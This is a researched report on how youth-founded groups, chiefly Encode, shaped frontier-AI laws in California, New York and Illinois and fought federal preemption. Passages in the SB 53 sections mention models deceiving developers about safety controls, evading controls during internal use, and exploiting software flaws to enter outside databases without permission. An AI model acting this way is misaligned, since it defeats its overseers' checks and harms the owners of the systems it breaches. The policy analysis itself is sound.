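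The movement behind the strikes has since shrunk. Police estimates cited in Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants* suggest that a protest before the 2025 election drew 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with about 20,000 before the 2021 election. The Greens' gains among young voters also faded. DW, the German public broadcaster, reported that many young people voted for tiny parties in the 2024 European election. It quoted a 19-year-old Fridays for Future activist who was "very disappointed" with the coalition the Greens had joined.

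Lawsuits don't need large crowds, and they have multiplied. Kirchner's *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz* (2026) reported on 1 October that four young tenants and Deutsche Umwelthilfe are challenging the new heating law. On 30 November, BUND and other claimants from the 2021 case filed a complaint against three newer laws, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026). One lets companies capture and store carbon dioxide, which BUND says will prolong the use of fossil fuels. Courts are slow, however, and the complaints against the 2024 amendment were still pending on 20 July 2026, when the claimants' lawyers sent the judges an update on how much further the government had retreated (Germanwatch, 2026).

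## What part did a youth-founded group play in state laws on frontier AI?

Encode started in 2020 as a network of student volunteers. By 2026 it had given up the kind of mass organising that made the climate strikes powerful, and had a staff of about ten who negotiated bills with legislators. It formally sponsored two California bills on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, and Encode says it helped there too. There is much stronger public evidence for its role in California than in the other two states.

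### From bail algorithms to catastrophic risk

Sneha Revanur founded the group, then called Encode Justice, at 15 to campaign against Proposition 25, a ballot measure that asked California voters whether a 2018 state law should take effect. The law would have abolished cash bail, the money that people awaiting trial pay for their release. Courts would instead have used statistical tools to score how likely each person was to miss a court date or commit another crime.

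Voters rejected the law in November 2020 by about 56 per cent to 44, a margin of some two million votes. The bail industry influenced that result more than students did. Bail bond companies, which the law would have put out of business, paid for the petition that forced the vote and then supplied most of the No campaign's money. Some civil rights groups, including Human Rights Watch, opposed the law because of the algorithms. Encode therefore probably made almost no difference to the outcome, which preserved a cash bail system that many critics of the algorithms also disliked.

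In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Revanur said that in 2020 she worried that AI would not be good enough, and that officials would defer to biased or unreliable software to save time. Friends tried and failed to persuade her that much more powerful systems were coming. She changed her mind after ChatGPT came out in her first year at college and she began using language models every day. She now thinks society underestimates what AI will be able to do. Encode works mainly on catastrophic risk, but also on deepfakes and children's safety.

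### Why Encode left the volunteer model

In its early years Encode Justice ran chapters of high school and college students. The network could get many people to phone their members of Congress or act together in one state. Revanur, its founder, said it was hard to turn the work of unpaid students into political results, and that the "cost-benefit analysis just wasn't really making sense." That is her judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what Teles and Schmitt wrote about mass phone calls becoming less effective.

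Encode now recruits organisations that already have firm views, such as child safety groups, and lets them make their own case. It also employs people with conventional policy careers. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, has law and public policy degrees from Stanford and worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to a speaker's biography that Encode republished. When a partner asks Encode to support a child safety bill, Calvin first checks it for free-speech problems, which also split young campaigners over KOSA.

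Encode's record on frontier AI therefore shows what a youth-founded organisation can do after it hires adults.

### The nuclear launch clause

Encode also lists a federal success, a provision in the annual defence act for 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. On its home page, Encode calls it "our provision" and the first American law on AI in nuclear launches. According to the group, the provision made it official policy that AI must never compromise nuclear safeguards and that a launch must always require positive human action by the president.

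The act does contain such a statement, though in softer words. It declares as policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It sets no penalty. The Defense Department had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision in November 2024. The clause put an existing commitment into a statute, which makes it harder for a later administration to drop quietly. The only evidence that Encode influenced the wording is the group's own claim.

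### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Encode sponsored it with two adult-run groups, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin had worked. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train.

According to the Assembly privacy committee's July 2025 analysis, SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to adopt a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have updated the rules. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10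 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would have been around $10 million and $30 million.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Revanur says Encode recruited labour unions and Hollywood actors to support it and coordinated letters of support. She also says the sponsors were present for many of the negotiations. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

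Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his message he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

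Newsom's objection to singling out developers by size does not fully explain his veto. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also singles them out by size, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adding a revenue test. The duties changed, however, as SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models, require shutdown capability or audits, or create a new state board.

### The governor's experts

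After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the subject. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues. They took no position on any bill and summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They reasoned that developers know most about their own models, so the state should let them design their safety practices, make them disclose those practices and give outsiders a way to check.

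The argument relied on examples from two older industries. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about lung cancer, which the writers took as a reason to force AI companies to publish their own risk assessments. Energy companies had simulations that predicted severe climate damage, and independent checks of that evidence might have led governments to act sooner, so the writers also wanted outside evaluation of AI models. They recommended an incident reporting system, and they wanted wider protection for whistleblowers because a company may break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

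These recommendations became the core of SB 53. Encode said so itself when Encode (2025) welcomed the amendments that put them into the bill.

### SB 53

The Senate passed Wiener's new bill by 37 votes to none on 28 May 2025, when it dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The duties on safety plans came in July, after the experts had reported. The unanimous vote therefore doesn't show how senators viewed those duties, the part of the law that matters most for frontier AI.

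The July version required large developers to publish a safety plan and a report with each new model, and to tell the Attorney General about serious incidents within 15 days. Developers had to explain whether and how they managed risks that could kill or injure more than 100 people or cause a billion dollars in damage, but it set no safety standards.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI had no formal position against it by the end, but Revanur says the company was lobbying against it.

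#### Where the audits came from

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors "had to negotiate away" third-party audits, which she called central to the original bill. According to the Assembly privacy committee's papers, however, SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the committee on 16 July. The committee's staff pointed out that the expert group had recommended outside checks and that New York's bill had included audits. Wiener then agreed to an amendment requiring yearly audits from 2030, giving the auditing industry four years to grow.

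The staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They also acknowledged the main objection, raised in comments on the expert group's draft, that there were few qualified auditors, no agreed standards, and little outside access to the models auditors would have to examine. The committee chose the distant start date to address this objection.

The clause lasted about seven weeks before legislators removed it to meet opponents' objections. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for a developer to have the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to the committee's September analysis. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, in the newsletter Transformer, noted that OpenAI's complaint that regulation stifles innovation looked weaker because the bill no longer required audits and would cover only the biggest companies.

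Encode may have wanted audits and argued for them in private, but a legislative committee added them to SB 53. When the sponsors lost the provision, it had been in the bill for only part of the summer.

The last public hearing gave outsiders little chance to change the bill, because the bargaining had already finished. When it returned to the committee on 11 September, the chair allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes apiece, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee approved it 12 to 1 that day, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records, and the Assembly passed it the next day with seven members against.

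#### What Encode can show

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer about how well its safety controls are working and the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe, a category that Senator Wiener's office described as a world first. His office also stressed that the law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

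Encode is listed as one of the bill's three sponsors, which documents its part in the bill but not in any particular clause. Revanur says that industry tried to remove the bill's coverage of models that a company uses internally without releasing them, and that keeping it was "primarily the result of us really negotiating really hard." The most capable models are often not public, so a law that applied only at release would not cover them.

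The bill covered internal use by 8 July, and the expert group had already argued that oversight should cover it, since a capable model might evade controls before anyone outside the company saw it. The claim is therefore only that Encode defended the clause. The final clause was also weaker than the July version, which would have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. Under the final law they send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, which still gives the state information it had no right to before. Nobody outside the negotiations has confirmed who saved the clause. A letter from an industry group asking for its removal, or a statement from Wiener's staff, would settle much of the question.

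### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. As passed, it required developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

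The industry association CCIA objected that the bill gave no way to judge whether a safeguard was appropriate, and that developers cannot foresee everything others might do with a model. The first objection resembles the vagueness ruling against California's design code. Supporters could answer that a duty to act reasonably is common in other areas of law, and that a more exact rule would soon be out of date.

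Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 under terms that removed much of this. New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in the next session, and the legislature passed the agreed changes in early 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the changes brought the act closer to California's law. Developers must publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

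Published accounts differ on whether New York's RAISE Act requires audits. The California committee listed audits as part of the act in July 2025, but it cited an earlier version of the bill. Dougherty wrote that the act requires one audit, when a developer first grows large enough for the act to apply, whereas the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says it requires none. The law firm's reading fits the amended act better.

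New York has no formal role for outside sponsors, so there is no official list of them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* credits Bores and Gounardes for the bill. Encode claims a part in it, and Revanur herself says its job in New York was easier because California had gone first.

The sponsors took a bigger risk than the advocates did. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, spent $8 million to defeat Bores when he ran for Congress in 2026. Groups that favour stricter rules spent more than $18 million to help him, according to a Politico article that Encode republished. Bores narrowly lost the primary in June to Micah Lasher, another sponsor of the RAISE Act.

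### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, which California's legislators had removed from their own bill as too much for the industry. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored SB 315, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The clause removed in California would have started audits two years after that.

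The law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and developers must publish the audit results. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, employees must have an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and must get monthly updates on its response. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, told a committee in May that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to follow. The law reduces that difficulty by limiting what auditors judge. They check whether a company has kept to its own framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. They don't need a national standard to tell whether a company ran the tests it promised.

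Under that approach, a company with a weak framework can pass the audit. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53 with Encode, made this criticism of a law he had helped to shape. A developer could promise to do four things and do all four, and the auditor would confirm it, but the model might still be too dangerous to release. Next, he wants outsiders to judge the risk itself.

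OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill was a change from 2025, and Revanur offered several explanations. She said OpenAI's own researchers had objected to what its lobbyists were doing. She also said that critics such as Encode had kept up the pressure while still talking to the company, even after it subpoenaed Encode, and that heavy spending against legislators was not working. She added that she "wouldn't overclaim" credit for the change. OpenAI may also have had a simpler reason. It told an Illinois committee that it wanted states to adopt matching rules, and a company that already complies with two laws loses little by accepting a similar third one.

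Encode's co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, commented on the law in local news coverage when Pritzker signed it, and Encode says it attended the ceremony. Neither shows that Encode influenced the law's text, so its role remains a claim.

### How the four bills compare

The table draws mainly on Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the Assembly committee's analyses, Davis Wright Tremaine and Latham & Watkins.

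| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Signed, July 2026 |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with parts removed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
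| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Evidence of Encode's part | Documented as a sponsor | Documented as a sponsor | Claimed | Claimed |

All three laws leave out SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the general shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and found the same shift in a Michigan bill. Within that narrower scope, the rules have become stricter again, first with New York's shorter deadline and then with Illinois's audits.

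The narrower approach has attracted support from people who disliked SB 1047's kind of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the three laws as evidence of a consensus that Congress should adopt nationally.

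Companies readily accept this consensus because it asks for much of what they had already promised. Revanur concedes that many developers were already publishing safety plans, and says Encode's usual method is to find something that a few companies do voluntarily and make it compulsory for all of them. The legal change is still real, because a company can now be fined for breaking its published framework, whereas it can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. She thinks the larger gain is having state agencies with the staff and experience to act quickly if Congress does not.

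### Would SB 53 have passed without Encode?

The interviewer from 80,000 Hours put to Revanur the sceptic's case that SB 53 was a much weaker bill than SB 1047 and passed after the mood had changed. By 2025 new reasoning models had alarmed many people in Sacramento. Incidents since then have strengthened the case for the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Singer and co-writer Cuéllar both worked on the expert group's report, so they are judging a law based on their own advice.

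The public record adds to the sceptic's case. The governor had commissioned the report, which made it awkward for him to veto a bill that carried out its recommendations. In their letter of support, the sponsors called the report the foundation of the bill. The committee's staff can name a source for most of the main clauses, usually the experts, SB 1047, the RAISE Act or European law. Anthropic had recently proposed the $100 million revenue test that the bill originally used. Wiener, Bores and Gounardes were also capable legislators who wanted these laws and were willing to fight companies for them.

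Revanur accepted most of this and said the victory was not "against all odds". She argued that the campaign for SB 1047 had prepared the ground by building a coalition, getting legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier AI, and giving Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office. She said it had also caused so much controversy that Newsom felt he had to respond, and he did so by convening the experts whose report led to SB 53.

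The last step in that argument is well supported. Wiener's office and the Assembly committee both date the expert group to the veto, and the governor would have had less reason to set one up without a bill to veto. It is less clear that SB 1047 needed Encode. The bill had a determined author and two other sponsors, and a tweet from Elon Musk and the opposition of the largest technology companies probably drew more attention to it than any student group did.

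SB 1047 may also have done the cause some harm. Revanur says there is "some story" in which the bill asked for too much too soon, and that Encode has been more cautious since. If the fight taught legislators to avoid the word "liability", as she suggests, it made a transparency law easier to pass but anything stronger harder.

California would probably have passed some transparency law without Encode, given the experts' report, Wiener's persistence and the two other sponsors. Encode most plausibly influenced the details, especially the clause on internal use. Those details matter because other states copy the law, but so far the evidence that Encode secured them comes from the group itself.

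The work has now moved from legislatures to agencies. Singer and colleagues list choices that California still has to make, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Revanur says Encode is pressing California and New York to hire experts and fund the offices that enforce the laws. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies. The summaries will give outsiders their first chance to see whether SB 53 brings in information that developers would otherwise have kept to themselves.

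## What did youth groups add to the fight over a federal ban on state AI laws?

Congress could undo much of what Encode and its allies won in the states with one clause in a federal law. Since 2025, the White House, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the technology industry have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a ban. Encode says it helped organise the opposition, and Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance signed joint letters. But governors, state attorneys general, parents and musicians also fought the bans, and many of them had more influence over Republican senators than a youth group could have.

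### The case for one national rule

The most common argument for federal preemption is cost. A company with customers in every state must follow every state's law, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. The Office of Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, gives the example of California's AB 2013, which makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of a patchwork of 50 state regimes, and Jung (2026) quotes him with sympathy in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

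The White House also argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Bullock (2026), who supports strict safety rules, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that state governments lack the staff to run a complicated system. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors will be tempted to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and withdraw the licences of bad ones. Bullock also argues that federal officials could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, since Elon Musk's company xAI can comply with California's law by publishing a minimal one.

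Opponents reply that there is little patchwork to fix, since the three state laws on frontier AI closely resemble one another. Their stronger argument is that a ban would block the laws that states might write in the next few years, when the models will be more capable, and Congress might put nothing in their place. Congress rarely passes technology laws, as the KOSA campaign showed, while states pass them often.

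### The attempts of 2025

The first attempt at a ban came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and put nothing in their place. Senate rules require everything in such a bill to concern money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funds for AI infrastructure.

Senator Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. She first agreed to a five-year version of the ban that would have exempted some laws on children and artists, then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the ban. The Senate deleted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Even Cruz, who had backed the ban, voted to remove it. The margin exaggerates how many senators had opposed the ban, because its supporters had little reason to go on record for it once it was certain to lose.

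Later that year, Republican leaders tried to put a ban into the annual defence bill, the same type of bill that had included Encode's nuclear clause. The final text, released on 7 December, did not include the ban.

Four days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, said a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order instructs federal officials, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that a particular state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a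 policy statement that would support one such argument, and EPIC told the FTC that it had no power to preempt state law either.

However, pressure can weaken a state law without a court victory. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, because legislators had already amended the act once.

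### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, unlike the 2025 proposals, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to licensed auditors. Bullock judged it the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrowed the ban.

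Under the draft, states could still regulate the deployment of AI but not its development, and the two were hard to separate. A state law forbidding chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, for example, sounds like a rule about deployment, but a company would comply mainly by training the model differently, which is development. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case, the court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, the draft could have overridden some states' chatbot laws as well as the three frontier AI laws.

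Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced on 18 June that more than 130 organisations had signed a letter asking Congress to reject the draft. In the full text, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, the signatories also warned that companies would claim almost any state AI law regulated development, and that an attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years contesting that claim.

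The sponsors then narrowed the ban in their FRONTIER Act, announced on 23 July (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their laws on child protection, privacy and consumer protection.

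On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override only less protective state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, for example, California's 15-day deadline would no longer apply, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours. Someone would also have to decide harder cases, such as whether the public is better protected by a yearly audit that checks only whether a company kept its promises or by a less frequent audit of whether the promises were good enough.

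No federal statute overrides state AI laws as of early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so the sponsors will probably find it easier to preserve stricter state laws. Trump could still veto the resulting bill, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

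### Who opposed the bans

Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025, and a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could not have defeated the first ban alone. They had more power over the defence bill, which needed 60 votes to end debate, but they would have had to hold up the whole bill to use it. Defeating the first ban therefore required opponents whom Republican members of Congress had reason to listen to, and such opponents were also useful in the second fight.

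State officials were the clearest example of opponents who did not need an advocacy group to persuade them, because the ten-year ban would have taken away some of their own powers. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did dozens of attorneys general from both parties. A South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat led a letter against the ban from 260 state legislators, which Encode publicised in a statement but did not organise.

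Musicians and child-safety groups had a more direct effect on Senator Blackburn. She had championed protections for musicians and children, and her compromise with Cruz failed over whether it protected them well enough. Conservatives who distrust large technology companies gave other Republicans a reason to vote the same way.

The adult-run group Demand Progress gathered much of the organised opposition. It had campaigned against the first ban, and its *250+ Orgs to Congress* describes the letter it organised against the defence-bill attempt. It also worked with Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation, another adult-run group, to collect more than 25,000 petitions asking a commission of House Democrats to oppose preemption, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*.

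Young people appear in smaller roles. Samara Gorton, a high school student in Design It For Us, wrote *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose* for Common Sense Media, opposing the Senate's 2025 version of the ban. Gorton argued that New York had just passed protections against AI companions and AI-made child abuse images, and that the Senate would endanger them while offering nothing in their place. The article summarized the opponents' case well, but it appeared on an adult-run group's site. Gorton asked readers to contact the majority leader, John Thune, and New York's two Democratic senators, who were unlikely to need persuading.

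### The monthly calls

By Revanur's account, Encode's main contribution was the less visible work of coordinating the coalition against preemption. She told 80,000 Hours that a colleague runs monthly calls to coordinate "hundreds of allies," and that Encode does this work with Americans for Responsible Innovation. Without that coordination, she said, some of the coalition's members would never have found one another. She also said that after three of these fights, Encode's partners trust its reading of a bill, so they will discuss a disputed line by phone instead of walking away.

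A staff of about ten could plausibly make a difference this way, because singers in Nashville and parents in Texas do not normally read the same drafts, and a ban hidden in a defence bill leaves opponents only days to respond. But Revanur's evidence is her own experience of the calls, so Encode's effect is not yet documented. A statement from a music group or a governor's aide that a call had brought them into the campaign would be enough to document it. Even then, it would be hard to argue that the bans would have passed without Encode, because the most influential officials had their own reasons to object and their own ways of reaching Congress.

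### Is a common opponent easier?

Revanur also said it is "a lot easier" to unite people with different goals against a common enemy than behind the same proposal. The 2026 letters are a rough test of this claim.

Fight for the Future, which had campaigned against KOSA, signed the June letter alongside Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance, which had campaigned for it. They could disagree about what a state should require of platforms and still agree that states should be free to decide. Unions, songwriters and anti-trafficking groups signed for the same reason. Encode is not on the list of signatories that Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, published.

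The alliance became less united once the sponsors offered better terms. Revanur had said in May that supporters of preemption could not produce a framework that would "get anyone to peel", but the FRONTIER Act won the backing of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. Trahan's office said in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* that the narrower ban had answered the group's central concern. Encode moved partway toward supporting the bill. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called it "very much a step in the right direction" but said that important issues remained, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

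These reactions suggest that groups unite against a common opponent only while it threatens all of them. The songwriters, the parents and the AI safety groups all stood to lose something from a broad ban. The narrower ban left most of their laws alone, and the groups concerned with catastrophic risk had to decide whether the proposed federal rules were worth losing the state rules they would replace. Bullock had predicted in July that most AI safety groups, and perhaps child-safety groups too, would drop their opposition if the ban covered only the laws that the federal rules replaced.

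Campaigners could still agree on positive demands. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations, including Encode and Design It For Us, sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, mandatory independent audits, and minimum federal rules that states could exceed. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, which had called the June draft "a disastrous proposal", to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law, signed as an individual.

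The demands go beyond anything Encode has won in a state, since none of the three frontier AI laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet. But the coalition was much smaller than June's. Only eight of its 20 organisations had signed the June letter, and the unions and artists' groups that signed it were absent. The comparison is loose, because different organisers may have asked different people. The signatories left protections for whistleblowers and for children using chatbots out of their minimum demands, and they did not endorse a bill. Revanur's claim holds up reasonably well, though broad principles were easier to agree on than the text of a particular bill.

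Trahan's November proposal for a federal floor matches the letter's third demand, but no public record connects the two. The June signatories had already asked for a floor, and Trahan had less need to compromise with Republicans after the midterms.

The youth-led AI safety group whose October platform Gold reported may face the same choice that Encode faced in July over the FRONTIER Act. Two of the group's four main goals, preventing catastrophic risk and letting states pass their own laws, would conflict if Congress offered strong rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for limits on state laws. The other two, on digital fakes and product design, resemble what young campaigners had already sought for deepfake victims and in the design codes.

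Youth groups had agreed on positive plans before. Design It For Us and Voters of Tomorrow signed Encode's plan for global action on AI by 2030, according to The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024*. Signing a plan is easy for a group because nobody has yet asked it to give anything up.

The coalition's success also has a simpler explanation than its unity. Opponents of a federal law win whenever Congress does nothing, and Congress usually does nothing about technology. KOSA had 76 supporters in the Senate in 2026 and did not get a vote there. Opponents of preemption needed far less support than that to keep state laws in force.

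## Which tactics move legislators?

Young campaigners usually combine several tactics, so the history of a single bill rarely shows which one worked. To test tactics separately, political scientists have randomly chosen which legislators to phone, brief or show a protest, then compared those legislators with the rest. Phone calls from voters raised support for one Michigan bill by about 12 percentage points, while briefings by lobbyists in two other states had no detectable effect. None of these experiments compared young campaigners with adults, so much of the answer still depends on the campaigns' own records, which suggest that a group gains most by helping a legislator who already wants the bill.

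### Calls from voters

In 2011 the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan and its partners were campaigning for a law requiring every public school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole of Michigan State University ran an experiment within the campaign, randomly assigning state legislators to get 22, 33, 65 or no calls from constituents. A consulting firm called people in the chosen districts, described the bill, asked them to support it, and connected those who agreed to their legislator's office. On the final vote, legislators in the groups that got calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those in the group that got none.

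The introduction to Bergan's summary on a London School of Economics blog gives the effect of the calls as 12 "percent", but the text below gives it in percentage points. If half of the legislators who weren't called backed the bill, a 12-point effect would mean 62 per cent support among those who were, while a 12 per cent effect would mean 56 per cent.

Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators seldom hear from constituents except on the most prominent issues, so a handful of calls may be enough. He warns that the bullying bill had little media coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on it, so he expects calls to have smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues. KOSA and the federal ban on state AI laws were much more prominent than the Michigan bill.

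Bergan had already tested emails in New Hampshire, where messages from constituents raised legislators' support for smoke-free workplace bills, according to the university's news site, MSUToday (2023). *Writing Your Representatives*, Michael Dickens's review of the evidence on such campaigns, reports a gain of 20 points from an average of three emails per legislator. That number of emails is less small than it seems because each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

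*How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) reports a survey of state legislators in which receiving more messages made no difference to how they responded on prominent issues and made them less responsive on obscure ones. The proposed explanation, similar to Teles and Schmitt's point about overused tactics, is that one more email now costs almost nothing to produce, so legislators rely on whether they trust the sender.

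Volume adds little, according to both the survey and the Michigan experiment. Their results differ on whether a modest campaign for an obscure bill can help. On that question the experiment deserves more weight because it recorded votes, while the survey recorded legislators' answers. A live call from a voter in the district also takes more effort than a form email.

### Lobbyists and donors

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether a lobbyist's expertise changes legislators' positions. They worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. One, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern, met randomly chosen members of a Southern lower house and briefed them on bills to help veterans. Members publicly supported a bill 13.5 per cent of the time when he had briefed them on it, against 16.3 per cent in the control group.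 In three further experiments in a Northern state, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed legislators research on education funding. The researchers counted how many legislators tweeted their support and again found no effect.

The tweets are a weak test of the briefings. Fewer than 4 per cent of the control groups tweeted, and in the last experiment nobody in either group did, so the briefings could hardly have lowered the rate. The veteran's experiment is more convincing because he met the members in person and the researchers counted who became a cosponsor.

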